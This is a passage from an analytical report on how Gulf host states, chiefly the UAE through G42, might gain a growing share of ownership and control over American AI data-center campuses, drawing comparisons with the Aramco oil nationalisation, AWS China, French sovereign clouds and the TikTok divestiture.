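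The previous section assumed that a gigawatt earns $15 billion a year in rent and costs $1 billion to run, and that a third of the remainder pays for the buildings and power. The chip owners get the other two-thirds but lose $4.55 billion a year as the chips age. Each percentage point of ownership is then worth:

(⅔ × $14 billion − $4.55 billion) ÷ 100 = $48 million a year

The host gains 31 points and earns about $1.5 billion a year more than it did at the start, while the American company earns that much less. This estimate ignores interest and depends heavily on rents. If rents were $10 billion a year instead of $15 billion, the host's gain would shrink to about $450 million a year.

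The American company also pays more to use the site. At the same rental price, its lease-back costs $2.3 billion in the first year and $3.1 billion after ten years. It has to find another 256 megawatts elsewhere or do without, though a company with growing computing needs would probably be building other sites anyway.

A service agreement would give the company some income in return. Aramco's former owners received a fee of about 0.8 percent of the 1980 price of Saudi oil. The same percentage of $15 billion in rent is $120 million a year, which is about three times the labor cost in Epoch AI's model of a 1-gigawatt site but less than a tenth of the profit the company would have given up. The fee alone would be a poor reason to stay. The computing the company could still lease would matter more, just as access to oil mattered more to Aramco's owners.

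A 51 percent stake would not automatically give the host control. The partners would need to agree on who chooses the users, installs software updates, holds the administrators' passwords and decides when to replace the chips. The 1972 agreement required both partners to approve major decisions. If a campus agreement applied the same rule to these decisions, the American company could keep a veto after losing its majority.

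Taking a majority stake could also cause the host regulatory trouble in the United States. The chip exemption for American companies in the UAE, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), also covers their subsidiaries. If the host owned 51 percent of the company holding the chips, that company might no longer count as the American partner's subsidiary and would then need its own approval. A host in the UAE might therefore prefer to stop at 49 percent, or to hold its chips through a company that already had approval.

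### Local control of foreign clouds and apps

China has gone furthest in requiring local control of foreign cloud services. The Chinese company Beijing Sinnet Technology agreed in August 2016 to operate Amazon's cloud service in the Beijing region, according to Pandaily's *Amazon Sells AWS China for 2 Billion Yuan Over Compliance Issues*. In November 2017, Sinnet agreed to buy the service's servers and other equipment. Fortune's *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017) gives the price as up to 2 billion yuan, or about $301 million.

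Amazon said it "did not sell its business in China". A spokesperson told Silicon UK that Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some of the technology needed for cloud services, so Amazon had sold physical equipment and kept its intellectual property. Sinnet therefore gained control of the machines and their daily operation, and continued to sell services built on Amazon's technology.

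The sale was also gradual, at least on paper. Jiang (2017), in *Amazon Sells AWS Assets in China to Comply With Chinese Law*, reports that the contract was a master agreement for selling assets "in stages". Sinnet was operating Amazon's service before it bought the servers, whereas the Saudi state bought Aramco first and replaced its American managers later.

A Chinese data center company, 21Vianet, has operated Microsoft's Azure service in mainland China under license since the service opened there in 2014. 21Vianet controls the data centers and deals with customers, while Microsoft owns the software and supplies new versions.

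A Gulf government would find the Chinese approach hard to copy in full. Amazon and Microsoft accepted local operators because they wanted Chinese customers and had no other way to serve them. Most of the planned computing at the Abu Dhabi campus is for American companies, which could use it to serve customers anywhere. The UAE could more easily require a local operator for its own government's work than for OpenAI's training runs.

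European governments have mostly used local operators for sensitive work. SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's label for secure cloud services, limits non-European owners to 24 percent of a provider individually and 39 percent together. The French companies Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to sell Microsoft's cloud services under French control. The French defense company Thales controls S3NS, which does the same with Google's technology. The French companies own and operate these services, while Microsoft and Google keep their software and receive business they might otherwise lose. Both also continue to run their ordinary clouds in France, so the French-controlled services add to the American business without taking over any of it.

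An earlier German attempt failed. In 2016 Microsoft opened a separate cloud in Germany and let T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, control access to customers' data. The service was cut off from Microsoft's global network, which limited what it could offer. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. An AI campus under local control could have the same problem if its operator got new models or software later than everyone else.

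TikTok is closer to the oil takeovers because the host government demanded that an existing business change owners. American law required ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to sell its American operation or have the app banned there. The two sides argued for years before ByteDance completed a deal in January 2026.

According to TechInformed, Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX were each to take 15 percent of the new American company. ByteDance was to keep 19.9 percent, and affiliates of its existing investors were to hold 30.1 percent. That leaves 5 percent for the smaller new investors. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) lists Michael Dell's family office and two investment firms among them. A seven-member board oversees the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026).

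The new company controls American users' data, which it keeps on Oracle's servers. It also reviews the app's code, sets the rules for what users may post and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data (Fortune, 2026). But ByteDance still owns the algorithm, which it licenses to the new company, and still earns meaningful revenue from the business. The arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Aminoil had a similar experience in Kuwait, where the government rejected its offer to become a contractor in 1971 and was discussing much the same idea six years later.

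The TikTok buyers also have close ties to the Abu Dhabi campus. Oracle is to help operate Stargate UAE, Silver Lake is a shareholder in G42, and the same Emirati royal is behind both MGX and G42. All three buyers have now taken part in a forced but negotiated change of ownership in which the former owner kept the core technology. If Abu Dhabi ever wanted such a deal for an AI campus, the TikTok sale would give it a more recent model than the oil agreements of 1972.

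Local companies in China, France and the United States gained control of data and operations, and in some cases equipment, but none came to own the foreign company's software. A Gulf takeover would probably go no further. G42 or Humain could own the chips and run the site while still paying OpenAI for its models.

### Signs of a gradual takeover by late 2026

| Sign | Position in early December 2026 |
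|---|---|
| Host companies own a growing share of the chips | G42 and Humain were buying chips, but American companies were due to get most of the UAE's imports |
| Local staff replace American operators | Not planned at Stargate UAE; G42 already ran smaller sites |
| The host gets a larger guaranteed share of compute | The reported 20 percent share for G42 was unchanged |
| The host wins better terms when contracts are renewed | No renewal was public, and the length of the main lease was secret |
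| One state demands terms its neighbor has won | The UAE had a chip exemption that Saudi Arabia lacked |

A chip purchase by a state-linked company is weak evidence of a takeover. If G42 owns the first chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI uses them, the campus already has something like a lease-back, even though no American company has sold its share. Stronger evidence would be G42 buying the replacements for chips that Oracle or Microsoft had owned.

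By September 2026, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. This was the largest possible change in ownership at the time, and it would have increased American ownership, whereas the oil takeovers reduced it. The executives were trying to keep G42's access to chips after its exemption expires in April 2027. Another option was to create a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment on the talks.

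An American majority would be participation in reverse, with the host selling control to secure its supplies. Washington could change the rules for American-owned companies too, so The Next Web goes too far in arguing that ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing. But the talks show how much G42 might give up for a steady supply of chips, so an Emirati demand for more control over its American partners is unlikely before April.

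The United States was also gaining a closer view of G42's sites. In February a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its computing clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. After a meeting with Emirati officials in March, the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also tied the UAE's continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance".

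The UAE made more progress on local skills. G42's subsidiary Core42 took 20 megawatts in a Minneapolis data center in May as part of its effort to compete for AI business in the United States, as Bloomberg Government's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reports. Inception42's November deal with OpenAI also commits the two to building AI products together for large Emirati organizations, according to Stanciuc. This work gives G42 experience with customers and software, but Stargate UAE is several times larger than any site G42 is known to have run. Having G42 engineers take over a section of that cluster from Oracle would be much stronger evidence that the host could manage without an American operator.

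The UAE's own need for computing is likely to grow. In April 2026 the government set a goal of using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, EconoTimes reports. If G42's chips can't meet that demand, the government could ask for a larger share of the campus. It could also buy more computing from OpenAI, so a clearer sign of a gradual takeover would be a contract that guarantees the government a set amount of capacity.

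G42 is looking for new chip suppliers, but the candidates named in The Star's *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025) are all American. Buying from them would make G42 less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on Washington, whereas a large order from Huawei would reduce its dependence on Washington too.

Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus across several sites may give the host more chances to bargain. If each site has its own lease, the host could ask for a larger share at one without reopening the terms at the others. ADNOC did something similar when it divided its offshore oil concession into three and chose partners for each. The first lease renewal would then show what the host could get from an American company that wanted to stay.

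Rivalry between neighbors could also start early. Saudi Arabia has an obvious reason to ask for a chip exemption like the UAE's, much as it and Qatar adopted Kuwait's 60 percent stake as their standard in 1974. But the Gulf states made those demands of the oil companies, whereas only the US government can grant a chip exemption. A Saudi demand for a larger share of an American company's computing would be much closer to what happened in oil, but no such demand was public by early December.
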